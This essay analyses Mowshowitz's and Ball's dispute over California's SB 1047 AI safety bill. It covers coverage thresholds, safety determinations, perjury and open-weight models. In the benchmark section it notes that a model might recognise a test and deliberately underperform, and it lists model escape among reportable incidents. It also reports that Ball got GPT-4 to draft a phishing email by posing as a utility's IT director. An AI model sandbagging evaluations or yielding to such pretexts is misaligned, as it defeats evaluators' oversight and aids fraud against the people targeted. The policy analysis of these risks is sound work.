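# Zvi Mowshowitz's clause-by-clause reading of California's SB 1047

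## The bill as introduced and Mowshowitz's verdict on it

On 7 February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have put safety duties on the developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. The California legislature passed an amended version in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, an early commentary that appeared on the forum LessWrong on 14 February, works through the bill clause by clause and then answers one critic, Dean Ball.

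Mowshowitz is an American writer and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. He writes about AI in his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, and Ball's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* put his output on the subject at well over 10,000 words a week. Ball wrote the newsletter Hyperdimensional and analysed state and local policy for a living. He was affiliated with the Hoover Institution at Stanford but said he did not write on its behalf. They disagree "profoundly", in Ball's word, about whether AI threatens human survival, and Ball thought this drove their disagreement over the bill. Ball later worked in the White House, where, according to his *Biography*, he was the main staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan. By August 2026 he was Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026),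 a hostile profile. Wiener has been elected to Congress, as CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) reported in November.

Wiener had put the idea forward in 2023 as SB 294, which his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* presented as a framework for testing advanced models, with strong liability for foreseeable damage. SB 1047 was the full bill. When he introduced it, his office argued in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that California had to act because Congress was paralysed and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI might not last. Wiener was the bill's author, and the outside groups that backed it as sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic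 Security California Action. Economic Security California Action cared a good deal about who gets access to computing power, and its *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024) discussed the bill's public computing cluster first and the safety rules second.

The essay has two halves. In the first, Mowshowitz reads the bill in order and ends with a few takeaways. His motto is "RTFC", for "Read the Card", a Magic player's advice to people arguing about what a card does. In the second, he replies to Ball's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, which he found through a link from the economist Tyler Cowen. Ball argued that the bill would impose the precautionary principle on all AI development and effectively outlaw new open-source models. Mowshowitz responds to no other critic there. Three months later, he surveyed a wider range of objections in *Q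 and A on Proposed SB 1047*.

Part of the dispute is about how to read a bill. Mowshowitz complains that critics imagine every law enforced to the letter, and he borrows a joke from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that if laws worked like that, everyone would be in jail within the week. Ball replied that he saw no other practical way to analyse legislation, and that relying on discretion only raises the question of whose discretion counts. Ball's argument is stronger for a new statute on a subject with almost no case law. The first half of Mowshowitz's reading mostly follows Ball's approach, which makes it more useful than the second.

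### Which models and which harms

The bill measured models by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic operations, used to train them. The bill as introduced, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the same figure as in Biden's executive order. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the 20 March version, quotes Wiener's reasoning that average performance rises predictably with training compute, while performance on any single task is harder to predict. The largest models at the time had probably used about 10^25 FLOP, so the next generation would be trained at a scale that nobody had tested.

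The bill's safety duties applied to "covered models", which section 22602(f) defined in two limbs. Under the first, a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or if it could reasonably be expected to have "similar performance" on the benchmarks (standard tests) commonly used for state-of-the-art models. The performance test was included because developers learn to get more out of each operation, so a fixed number would soon have missed models as capable as those it was meant to cover. The second limb covered a model that fell below the threshold on a specific benchmark but was "of otherwise similar general capability", so that a developer could not avoid the law because of one low score.

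Mowshowitz found this definition "clear as day". He was right about its aim, but its exact scope was unclear. He took it to cover any model trained on more than 10^26 operations, plus anything as good as the current state of the art, and he counted at most three existing models that might qualify: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and, with some doubt, Anthropic's Claude. Wiener's office, however, described the threshold as well above any existing system. The two accounts differ on what a model's performance must be similar *to*. If the comparison is with a model trained on 10^26 operations, nothing in February 2024 obviously met it; if it is with the best models on the market, GPT-4 did. The first reading fits the sentence better, but the drafters left the comparison unstated, and Ball, who called this second limb "a bit baffling", was right to ask "similar to what?" The phrase "in 2024"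 was also loose, since read literally it limited the compute test to models trained that year. The Judiciary Committee, looking at a reworded definition in the spring, still thought it lacked clarity and asked who would decide which benchmarks count.

Wiener's office estimated that training such a model would cost at least $100 million, but the definition in the bill as introduced contained no cost test.

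What the duties were meant to prevent appears in section 22602(n), which listed four kinds of harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously in ways that would be crimes if a human did them;
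- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

Any of these was a "critical harm". A "hazardous capability" was a model's capacity to enable such a harm in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without access to a covered model, even if the capacity appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to show it. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *On the Proposed California SB 1047* said that public libraries hold recipes for nerve gas, and asked whether a model that repeats them would be hazardous. Another reader pointed to the "significantly more difficult" wording, which deals with most such cases but not, as the first reader then objected, with a user who breaks a plot into innocent-looking pieces.

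Mowshowitz summed up the list as mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or something comparable. His summary is slightly too broad, because the dollar figure applied only to the two routes named. He did not object to the size of the figure, but the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, told the Judiciary Committee that $500 million was remarkably high and that testers would struggle to predict whether a model's damage would reach it.

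Mowshowitz also complained about the bill's definition of an open-source model as one that is freely available and "may be freely modified and redistributed". People often use the term for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. He asked whether "may" referred to law or practice, and wanted the definition to include models that people can modify illegally but easily. This is a fair drafting point, but it has almost no consequence in this version because the definition governed only the chapter of safety duties, where the term does not appear again. The term appears once elsewhere, in a clause about an advisory committee.

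### The provisions outside the safety duties

The core of the bill was a "positive safety determination", a developer's certified finding that it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability, together with precautions for developers who could not make that finding. Wiener also included a number of smaller provisions, which Mowshowitz went through quickly.

Section 22604 covered companies that rent out computing power. It defined a "computing cluster" as a set of networked machines with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, enough at full speed to reach the 10^26 threshold in about twelve days. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses, check the information every year, and keep its records for seven years. It also had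 to be able to shut everything down in an emergency. Mowshowitz described this in one neutral sentence, saying that the operator must check whether customers are trying to *train* a covered model. But the clause already applied only to customers using enough computing power for that, and it required the operator to assess whether they meant to *deploy* one. The bill's wording may well have been a drafting slip.

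Mowshowitz liked Section 22605 less. It would have required computing clusters, and developers selling access to covered models, to publish uniform prices and refrain from "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity". He wondered about the point of forbidding what is already illegal. His more serious worry was that sellers would become a kind of common carrier, obliged to serve every customer on the same terms and unable to choose who gets scarce capacity or to strike deals. He saw the appeal but also "clear economic downsides". The sponsors wanted to stop such deals. One of them, Economic Security California Action, told the Judiciary Committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, and could favour their own partners on price. The text was somewhat milder than Mowshowitz feared, because it required uniformity only "at a given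 level of quality and quantity" and subject to the seller's terms of service. That leaves room for volume discounts and perhaps for turning customers away.

Mowshowitz had the opposite complaint about the remedies in section 22606. He thought the fines limited and worried that the law had "not enough teeth". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, endorsing the bill in Wiener's press release, had asked for "legislation with real teeth". Under the section, the Attorney General was to sue anyone reasonably believed to be in violation. A court could impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million without wages, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. A court could also issue an injunction or order the developer to delete the model, but only in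 response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. (Damages to injured people and an order for a full shutdown were in a separate paragraph without that condition.) These terms support Mowshowitz's worry, because a company that ignored its safety duties but had not yet hurt anyone faced mainly a fine, and a firm expecting billions from a model could treat a tenth of the non-labour development cost as a business expense.

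The whistleblower section, 22607, barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who told the Attorney General about breaches of the safety duties. Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone needed to write this down, and saw "only the normal stuff" in it. That is about right, since the section relied on protections already in California's Labor Code, though it added that the Attorney General could publish complaints.

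He passed over the Frontier Model Division just as quickly, describing it as an office for "collecting reports and issuing guidance", which left out much of its role. The division, a new part of the state's Department of Technology, would have accredited outside auditors, published anonymised incident reports, drafted jury instructions for lawsuits by injured people, and convened a committee to advise the governor on when to declare an AI emergency. Its guidance would also have bound developers who lacked a safety determination. Ball paid it more attention, and predicted that the fees it could charge might become "a kind of implicit tax on AI activity". The bill capped those fees at the reasonable cost of running the office, but did not cap that cost.

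Mowshowitz's harshest words in the first half were for CalCompute, a proposed public cloud computing cluster for research into safe deployment and for "equitable innovation". He called it "a terrible idea", with no budget and no reason for the state to be involved, but added that it did not matter much, assuming it was small. He was right about the budget, since the section would have taken effect only if the legislature later funded it. He did not argue his objection on the merits, though there were arguments for the cluster. The Judiciary Committee cited a Washington Post report that Meta was aiming for 350,000 of the specialised chips used in AI while Stanford's language-processing group had 68. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, praised CalCompute even though it opposed the bill.

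### The verdict

Mowshowitz judged the bill a good-faith effort and on balance helpful. He most liked how little it required of developers behind the frontier. He described their burden as a "trivial amount of paperwork", which if anything overstates it, because the developer of a model outside the definition had no obligations under the safety section.

Nearly all of Mowshowitz's reservations were that the bill did too little for safety. The legislative findings mentioned weapons and cyberattacks but not existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and he called that a missed opportunity. A "full shutdown" stopped only the copies within the developer's control, which he thought would make it useless when it was most needed. Throughout the bill, he saw a Washington habit of checking for specific, named harms, even though a future model might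 have abilities that nobody anticipated or might know that it was being tested. He also doubted that the law could compel compliance, writing, "If you want to ignore this law, you probably can."

This is in slight tension with the second half, where he tells Ball that the requirements are "so insanely nothing" and that American industry can easily bear them. Both can be true, but the light requirements he defends to Ball are also a large part of what troubles him when he thinks about dangerous models. He reconciles the two by treating the bill as a beginning, good for "relatively mundane" catastrophes, on which lawmakers could later build. A LessWrong reader asked how passing one law changes the odds of passing the next. For a bill that helps only a little, the reader thought, that matters more than anything in the text. Mowshowitz doesn't answer this in the essay, beyond raising a worry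 about Congress.

That worry comes at the very start. Wiener had said he would cheer a strong federal law but was "not holding my breath". Mowshowitz agreed that Congress was dysfunctional, but still disliked California "trying to act like it is the federal government", even in a good cause. He expected the state to be able to impose its will on the biggest companies for now, but not once the stakes became high enough. He feared that the country would put its rules in a place where a sufficiently motivated developer could ignore them, and then never pass anything in Congress. Industry groups also wanted federal consistency, but their concern was the burden of complying with a patchwork of state rules. Another reader imagined Bay Area engineers evading the law by working remotely on a model that never touches a computer in California. Ball could not tell whether the bill applied only to Californian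 companies or to any model distributed in the state. The introduced text did not settle the question, since it put no territorial limit on either "developer" or "covered model".

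## The safety determination and the duties that followed from it

Section 22603 held nearly all of the bill's safety duties, arranged in the order in which a company builds a model. It applied to covered models that were not derivatives of someone else's. In the State of California's introduced text, the path ran as follows:

1. Before training, the developer decides whether it can make a positive safety determination (subdivision (a)). If it can, it certifies this, and most of the later duties fall away.
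2. If it can't, it must take nine precautions before training starts (b).
3. After training, it tests the model and tries again to make the determination (c).
4. If it still can't, it may release the model only with safeguards, and not at all if an unreasonable risk remains (d).
5. With or without a determination, it reports safety incidents within 72 hours (g).

### Before training

To make the determination, a developer had to rule out that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. The developer had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and consider what people might do to the model later, such as training it further, removing its safeguards or giving it new tools and data. Mowshowitz was very happy with that last requirement because it also covered software built around a model.

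Mowshowitz thought that if a model is worth training, its developer probably can't know before training it that it is safe. Ball similarly argued that developers can forecast scores on coarse benchmarks, but that models often pick up abilities in training that nobody predicted. The Judiciary Committee expected most developers to fail at this step. The determination before training was therefore an exemption for easy cases, and subdivision (b) was the ordinary route for a frontier model.

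The duties in (b) lasted until the developer could make a determination. The developer had to protect the model against theft, leaks and misuse, including by "advanced persistent threats", a security term for skilled and well-funded attackers. It had to be able to shut the model down and had to implement all "covered guidance", the bill's name for a broad set of official and industry standards. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" either that it would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harms. The protocol had to specify the conditions that would trigger a full shutdown, and to describe the tests and the passing results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of the protocol, review it every year and send the Frontier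 Model Division a copy. Under (b)(9), it could not train the model at all if an "unreasonable risk" remained that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

### The benchmark route

Under paragraph (a)(2), a developer could make a positive safety determination if its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that already had one, or than a non-covered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". Suppose a company planned to use more than 10^26 operations on an inefficient design and expected the result to do worse than an obviously harmless model already on sale. The company could file its certificate and skip the protocol and the tests.

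Mowshowitz worried about this shortcut and listed four ways it could fail. The first is cheating. A developer could leave relevant data out of training so that its model scores badly, or an earlier developer could have inflated its own scores by training for the tests, so that a rival that didn't would score lower. Second, a model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Third, the developer's forecast might be wrong, since a new model need not follow the usual relationship between training compute and performance. Fourth, the benchmarks might not measure the relevant abilities, since a model with mediocre general scores could still be unusually good at designing a pathogen.

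These are good objections, though the one about deliberate underperformance applies less to this clause than the others do. A developer using the shortcut was predicting a model's scores before that model existed. Underperformance by smaller models could distort a forecast based on them, but it is a bigger problem for the tests after training.

Subdivision (h) dealt with part of this. A developer could not rely on an "unreasonable" determination, meaning one that was wrong because the developer ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A risk was foreseeable if, by the time of release, it had been identified by another developer of a comparable model, the US AI Safety Institute (a federal body), the Frontier Model Division, or a testing or standards organisation that either of those two bodies cited. Once any of these had identified gamed benchmarks as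 a weakness, a developer who ignored the problem would lose its exemption. The cut-off date is odd, because a warning that came out during months of training could undo a determination that was reasonable when the developer made it. The list also left out dangers that only the developer had found, although a developer who knew of such a danger could hardly certify honestly that it had ruled it out.

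By 8 April, the amended bill also required that the new model have no "greater general capability" than the model it was compared with. This helps against gamed benchmark scores, but the amendment gave no method for measuring general capability without benchmarks.

The shortcut was narrower than Mowshowitz made it sound when he turned to Ball. Once someone else has a substantially better model, he wrote, "guess who is now positively safe?" He was wrong, because the better model needed a determination of its own, or else had to be non-covered and manifestly harmless. If OpenAI could not rule out a hazardous capability in its best model and released it behind safeguards, a rival just behind OpenAI could not use the shortcut. The drafters were right to write it this way, since a model slightly weaker than a dangerous one may also be dangerous. Mowshowitz's version would have exempted every dangerous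 model except the best. The clause also referred to how a model "will" perform, so it is unclear whether a developer could have used it at all for a model it had already trained.

### Testing, release and incidents

After training, a developer without a safety determination had to test the model as its protocol prescribed. If the results allowed a determination, the developer had to send the Frontier Model Division a certificate with its reasons, methods and results within 90 days, and no later than 30 days after release. It could therefore release the model before sending the certificate, and it did not need government approval first.

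Mowshowitz was startled that a developer that still could not make the determination was allowed to release the model anyway ("you can still deploy it at all?!"). The developer had to implement reasonable safeguards to stop people using the model or a derivative to cause a critical harm, and make the model's actions traceable as far as reasonably possible. Mowshowitz asked what safeguards could make such a release acceptable, and acknowledged that he might be misunderstanding. He had missed (d)(3), a few lines further down, which forbade release if there remained an unreasonable risk that an individual could use the hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

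Much therefore depends on the word "unreasonable", as a reader of the essay remarked in the comments. Another reader objected that nobody holds chainsaw manufacturers responsible for what a user might do. A third replied that selling bazookas is illegal for that reason. Under the bill, the developer would have decided whether its model was more like a chainsaw or a bazooka, and a court would have decided if the Attorney General disagreed.

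Mowshowitz also suspected that the drafters had not taken such releases seriously enough, and the text partly supports him. The bar on training in (b)(9) covered harm by "an individual, or the covered model itself", while the bar on release covered only harm by an individual. Read literally, the bar on release did not apply to a model that might cause a catastrophe by itself, though the developer's protocol still had to guard against that.

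A developer without a determination also had to file a yearly certificate, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, that described the model's hazardous capabilities and the risk that the protocol would fail to contain them. Every developer of a covered model had to report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them or having good reason to believe they had occurred. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, the unauthorised use of a hazardous capability, and sustained unsafe behaviour by a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user". Mowshowitz found that exception odd, because developers are supposed to stop models from obeying such requests. But any one of these events counted as an incident, and unauthorised use of a hazardous capability counted no matter who had requested it, so the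 exception mattered mainly for less serious misbehaviour.

### The dispute over precaution before training

Under the precautionary principle, anyone who wants to do something new must first show that it is safe. Ball claimed in his original post that the bill made developers apply this principle before training a model, not just before distributing it. Mowshowitz replied that he saw no such rule. As he read it, a developer who could not show in advance that a model was safe could still train it and certify it afterwards, and precautions applied only if that certification also failed. He called this "an escape clause" and asked whether anyone was seriously objecting to it. "But no one is saying you cannot train," he added, "unless I am missing something?"

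Ball's rebuttal quoted the opening of (b), which lists things to do "before initiating training", and called Mowshowitz "unambiguously wrong". Mowshowitz was wrong about the timing, but he made the mistake in his argument with Ball. His close reading earlier in the same essay had set out most of these duties correctly.

Mowshowitz also missed (b)(9), which does bar some developers from training. He omitted it from both his summary of (b) and the step-by-step guide he published in May. Ball had quoted the clause in full in the post that Mowshowitz was answering. But in his rebuttal, Ball left out this clause, his best evidence, when he reproduced only the first three duties and covered the rest with "much more in subsections (4) – (9)".

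Ball's description was still too strong. A coalition of industry associations went further and told the Judiciary Committee that the bill created a "perpetual catch-22", in which a developer had to test a model to show it was safe but could not train it until it had done so. The committee pointed out in its analysis that a developer only had to decide *whether* it could make the safety determination, and that one who could not was free to train with protections in place. That is also a fair answer to much of what Ball wrote. The bill required precautions before training, but not proof of safety. Even (b)(9) forbade only unreasonable risk, which is closer to ordinary negligence law than to the precautionary principle. The "regulatory process" that Ball thought might take months or years consisted of work the developer did itself and a document it sent to the state. The work might have been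 slow, but no official had to approve it.

By May, Mowshowitz had a better way to make his case. He argued that the determination was an optional exemption, and that the default was to secure the model during training and demonstrate its safety afterwards. The bill's text roughly matched this description, except for (b)(9).

### Covered guidance

A developer had to incorporate all covered guidance when it considered a determination, and implement all of it if it trained without one. The State of California's introduced text defined the term as "any of the following":

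- applicable guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and from the Frontier Model Division;
- industry best practices, including relevant precautions taken by developers of comparable models, and safety standards that experts in universities or nonprofits commonly recognise;
- applicable safety-enhancing standards from standards-setting organisations.

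Ball wrote "All of these things, not some" and sarcastically asked whether the sources would never contradict one another. Mowshowitz replied that the law does not work that way. He expected an extension of NIST's standards plus whatever the industry regarded as best practice. Citing the word "applicable", he predicted that California would review outside standards and decide which ones applied.

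Ball's reading fits the grammar better. "Any of the following" defines what counts as covered guidance and does not let a developer pick one item from the list. "Implement all" then requires the developer to follow every item. "Applicable" limits the official guidance and the formal standards, but not the middle item, industry best practices, which is the vaguest of the three. The bill did not assign anyone to decide what was applicable, though the Frontier Model Division could have issued guidance on the point. Ball's paraphrase was also inaccurate. It changed "applicable guidance" from NIST and the new division to "anything recommended by" NIST and the state, and it left out industry best practices, the part of the definition most likely to match what the large companies already did.

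If two standards conflicted, a court might have held that a practice that breaks another recognised standard is not a best practice. It would hardly have concluded that nobody may train a model, but developers would have had to guess how it would rule. Wiener told the Judiciary Committee that he had deliberately left the definition open because the field was changing and nobody could yet list the right guidelines. The committee's analysis still called the language "arguably overly vague", and Wiener agreed to keep working on it.

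### Perjury

Under (a)(3), a developer who made a determination before training had to certify its basis "under penalty of perjury". Later certificates did not include those words. Mowshowitz's essay never mentions the provision, a real omission in a clause-by-clause reading, and Ball was right to complain about it.

Ball then claimed that being wrong about a determination was itself perjury, "not a fine, not a loss of license, a felony", with a risk of four years in jail. He questioned how an uncertain statement about the future could be the knowing falsehood that perjury usually requires, but set that doubt aside because he preferred to read the bill as written.

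But the bill used the term "perjury," which California law already defines. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025), the standard jury instruction, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false and intended to certify falsely. A defendant who "actually believed that the statement was true" is not guilty, even if the belief was mistaken. Ball's claim is therefore wrong even when taken literally.

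Mowshowitz made this reply himself in May, arguing that prosecutors charge people with perjury only for blatant lies, not mistakes, and rarely even then. He is mostly right about the law. To show that prosecutions are rare, he cited a figure of a few hundred federal prosecutions a year, but the bill's offence would have been a state crime, so the figure is weak evidence of what a Californian prosecutor would do.

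Neither of them mentioned that the same jury instruction, following section 125 of the Penal Code, treats an unqualified statement as knowingly false when the speaker does not know whether it is true. An executive who certified flatly, with more confidence than the evidence allowed, that an untrained model would have no hazardous capability might have fallen under this rule. A company with lawyers could have avoided that risk by certifying what (a)(3) asked for, which was the basis for concluding that the developer could *reasonably* exclude such a capability.

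The introduced bill had no clause protecting honest mistakes, but the 20 March version that the Judiciary Committee analysed did. Under it, a developer that made a "good faith error" still counted as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. Ball's posts predate this clause, so he can't be faulted for not accounting for it. The protection was also narrow, because a developer that discovered its error six months after training had already missed the deadline. Lawmakers later removed the perjury provision.

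### The letter of the bill and its enforcement

Most of these quarrels are about whether to judge a bill by its words or by how officials will probably apply them. Mowshowitz argued for the second on the grounds that nobody enforces every law to the letter, and this also explains his impatience with Ball. He thought critics give the same dire warnings about every proposal to regulate AI, whatever its text, and he headed this part of the essay "Crying Wolf".

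Ball answered that officials do enforce plenty of law as written, and cited the experience of people who have tried to build nuclear power plants in America in the last half century. Where officials do have discretion, he saw it as part of the danger. He argued that agencies have spent two decades stretching the law to increase their own power, under both parties, and he expected AI to become more political. Courts can narrow a bad statute, but only through litigation that is slow and expensive enough to bankrupt a young company. He also thought that Mowshowitz was defending a system of overregulation and uneven enforcement that almost nobody likes, and that Mowshowitz himself disliked in housing and nuclear power.

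Ball and Mowshowitz each read the bill literally in some places and more leniently in others. Ball said that he read it to the letter, but he left its very broad definition of artificial intelligence out of his criticism because he suspected that the courts would narrow it. He had the same kind of doubt about his perjury argument but made it anyway. Mowshowitz trusted officials to apply covered guidance sensibly, yet he read as literally as Ball did when he looked for gaps in the safety rules. He assumed that developers would game the benchmarks and that a full shutdown would cover only what the definition covered.

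Mowshowitz's inconsistency is the easier one to defend. It makes sense to read loopholes strictly and burdens with some allowance for common sense, because a prosecutor can decline to enforce a duty in the law but cannot enforce one that the drafters left out. In May he also granted that imagining a hostile government is an excellent way to find places where a law invites abuse, as long as one doesn't treat the result as a forecast.

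However, Mowshowitz should have made a smaller allowance. The bill as introduced required the Attorney General to sue suspected violators, which on paper left little room for leniency. Section 7 directed courts to construe the act "liberally" to achieve its purposes, so a judge interpreting a vague duty would have had a reason to read it broadly. Mowshowitz had passed over that section as boilerplate.

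## Whether the bill would have outlawed open models

Ball's most alarming claim was that SB 1047 would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". The bill contained no such ban, so this was a prediction about what several clauses would do together. Put in steps, the argument of Ball's original post and his rebuttal runs as follows:

1. The bill covered any model that performed as well as the largest ones, whatever it cost to train, so it would reach small developers too.
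2. Open-weight models will reach that level of performance.
3. The developer of an open-weight model cannot reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, because the definition includes capabilities that appear only after other people modify the model.
4. Without that finding, no developer could meet the conditions for releasing a model's weights.
5. So the bill would in practice ban new open models.

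After Mowshowitz pointed out that most open models are modifications of other open models, Ball conceded that in the last step he should have written "new open-source foundation models", meaning models that a developer trains from scratch. Even that is too broad, because the bill did not restrict foundation models well behind the frontier. The argument also rests on the premise, which Ball stated at the start, that open-source AI is good for the world on balance. Someone who rejects that premise could accept all five steps and welcome the result.

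### Who the performance clause would have reached

The first step in Ball's argument is correct: the clause on similar performance took no account of a developer's size or budget, although Wiener had promised that the standards would apply "only to the largest models, not startups". Ball thought this mattered most for open models because their developers compete on efficiency. The model behind ChatGPT in 2022 had hundreds of billions of parameters. By early 2024, new open models with a small fraction of that number were matching or beating it almost every week, and he expected the same to happen to GPT-4.

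Mowshowitz's answer was mostly about models that already existed. He wrote that open models did "not remotely reach" OpenAI's level, so the bill covered none of them and at most three closed models. He suspected that developers whose open models seemed to match GPT-4 on benchmarks were gaming the tests, and he suggested that they stop. (Inflated scores might have brought a developer under the law through a clause based on benchmarks.) On whether open models would reach OpenAI's level, he allowed that "maybe some will in the future", and named Meta and the French company Mistral as the likely candidates if OpenAI took a while to release GPT-5.

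That condition assumes a threshold that rises with the most capable models, so that a new model from OpenAI would exempt less capable ones. By May, the legislature had reworded the clause. In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, an article for the magazine Asterisk, Mowshowitz read the new wording as a fixed threshold, set at what a developer could have achieved with 10^26 operations in 2024. On that reading, he thought the bill covered no model yet released, not even GPT-4. But a fixed threshold also helps Ball's argument in the long run, because ever smaller developers will be able to reach the 2024 level.

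Ball objected to Mowshowitz mentioning Mistral alongside Meta. Mistral was less than a year old and probably had fewer than 50 employees, while Meta had more than 60,000 and a market value above $1 trillion. The objection is fair, since Mowshowitz had said "not small start-ups" right after naming one. Mowshowitz's underlying point was that a company trying to compete with the leaders should have the same duties as them. Ball wanted many more companies to try, and noted that OpenAI had been a minor player a few years before.

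Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, made the related complaint that the clause was anti-competitive because it denied efficient newcomers lower compliance costs. Mowshowitz replied that the bill was about capable models, and that 10^26 operations was only the best available proxy for capability. This is a good defence of the clause, but in making it Mowshowitz accepts Ball's first step, because the bill would have deliberately covered a small company with a sufficiently capable model.

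### Hazards that appear after release

Ball's third step relies on section 22602(n)(2), which counted capabilities that appear only after outside experts have fine-tuned a model (trained it further on new data). To show how hard it would be to exclude such hazards, Ball got GPT-4 to write a phishing email by posing, in broken English, as the IT director of a wastewater plant who needed all employees to reset their passwords. He asked what the developer of an open model, whose safety features anyone can switch off, could do if OpenAI could not prevent this in a closed and heavily tested one. He compared the demand to asking Apple to guarantee that nobody will use a MacBook to cause substantial harm.

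The email is a weak example. It falls far short of a $500 million attack on critical infrastructure, and a hacker who writes good English needs no help with it. But the "significantly more difficult" test did have a problem, which Mowshowitz acknowledged in May. The bill compared a criminal using a model with one who had no access to *any* covered model. As covered models spread and made most complex work easier, more crimes would meet that test, whether the model involved was open or closed.

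Ball's point about modification is better, but the rule applied to closed models too. A company that kept its weights secret still had to assume experts had fine-tuned the model. The test was whether the underlying model had hazardous capabilities, so an open model that lacked them even after fine-tuning would have passed. Mowshowitz believed he could personally give reasonable assurance that every publicly available model, including GPT-4, lacked hazardous capabilities. If he was right, Ball's third step was false for open models at the level of early 2024 and would become true only as they grew more capable.

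At the next stage, a closed developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability could still release its model behind filters, monitor its use and cut off bad customers. An open developer could not rely on these measures, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the filters and use the model without being monitored. Yet the release rules in (d) required the developer to stop people from making a derivative that was then used to cause a critical harm, and (b)(1), which applied until the developer could make a safety determination, required protections against "unsafe modification". These clauses best support Ball's argument.

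Ball's claim that the rules made open release "impossible" goes further than the text, however. When he reproduced the three demands in (d)(1), he left off the opening words, which told the developer to "implement reasonable safeguards and requirements" to meet them, so the demands look like absolute guarantees. Under the full wording, an open developer could have argued that removing dangerous material from the training data and setting licence terms was as much as anyone could reasonably do. It might have lost, since (d)(3) separately barred release if an unreasonable risk remained.

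Mowshowitz largely accepted this fourth step but did not consider it an objection to the bill. He said critics were really arguing that open weights are unsafe and nothing can fix this, so any rule that depends on whether a model is safe becomes a ban. In May he granted that the bill might one day cap the capabilities of open models at some unknown level above GPT-4, while closed models with better safeguards went on improving. That is close to Ball's conclusion, and the two disagreed less about the bill's effect than about whether anyone should be free to release a model that fails the test.

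Mowshowitz made his own case less clear by describing the bill as a deliberate effort to target only frontier models that are "exclusively fully closed", a limit the bill did not contain. Its only provision written for open models created an advisory committee to write testing guidelines for open models without hazardous capabilities, look into tax credits for open models that were not covered, and advise on future policy. The drafters apparently assumed that open-source development would happen behind the frontier, and they offered nothing to a developer who wanted to release a covered model openly.

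### The derivative-model exemption

Mowshowitz also reassured readers that the main safety duties did not apply to derivative models. The bill as introduced defined these to include modified and unmodified copies of a model, and combinations of a model with other software. On his reading, a company that fine-tuned Llama, Meta's open-weight model, on legal documents would not have had to make a safety determination or write a safety protocol.

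This is nearly right, but the duties to report safety incidents and publish prices were not limited to non-derivative models, although the bill's definition of "developer" left out "an application developer using sourced models". An original developer releasing a model without a safety determination also had to set "reasonable requirements" for those who built on it, so a licence might have imposed some obligations on them.

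Ball was not sure that the exemption worked even this well. It excluded any "entirely independently trained" model, and he wondered whether that included a version of Llama fine-tuned without Meta's involvement. It almost certainly didn't, because such a model starts from Meta's weights. Ball dropped the question and made a better point, that the freedom to modify open models is worth little if nobody can release them.

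The exemption left the original developer answerable for the risk from modified models, since the definition of a hazardous capability, the safety protocol and the prohibitions on training and release all took account of what others might do with the model. This is somewhat reasonable, because the original developer does most of the development work and is the last party able to keep the weights private.

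But under the bill, a model remained a derivative no matter how much a second company changed it. Mowshowitz called this the bill's most serious known problem. In his example, a company called Acme takes Llama-3 400B, which Meta was then still training, and trains it with another 10^27 operations until it reaches the level expected of GPT-5. Acme's model would still be a derivative because it is a modified copy of Llama. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which Meta published in July 2024, reports that training the flagship model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so Acme would have used about 26 times as much computing power as Meta.

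The rule gives the wrong result for both companies here. Acme did nearly all the work and may have built something dangerous, but it is exempt from the duties to test the model and write a protocol. Any company could avoid most of the law the same way, by starting from an open model, however harmless. Meta is responsible for abilities that Acme paid for. Before releasing its weights, Meta would have to rule out everything a richer company might later make of them, which nobody can do. One critic went further and argued that publishing even untrained weights might be unlawful, because someone could train them into something hazardous.

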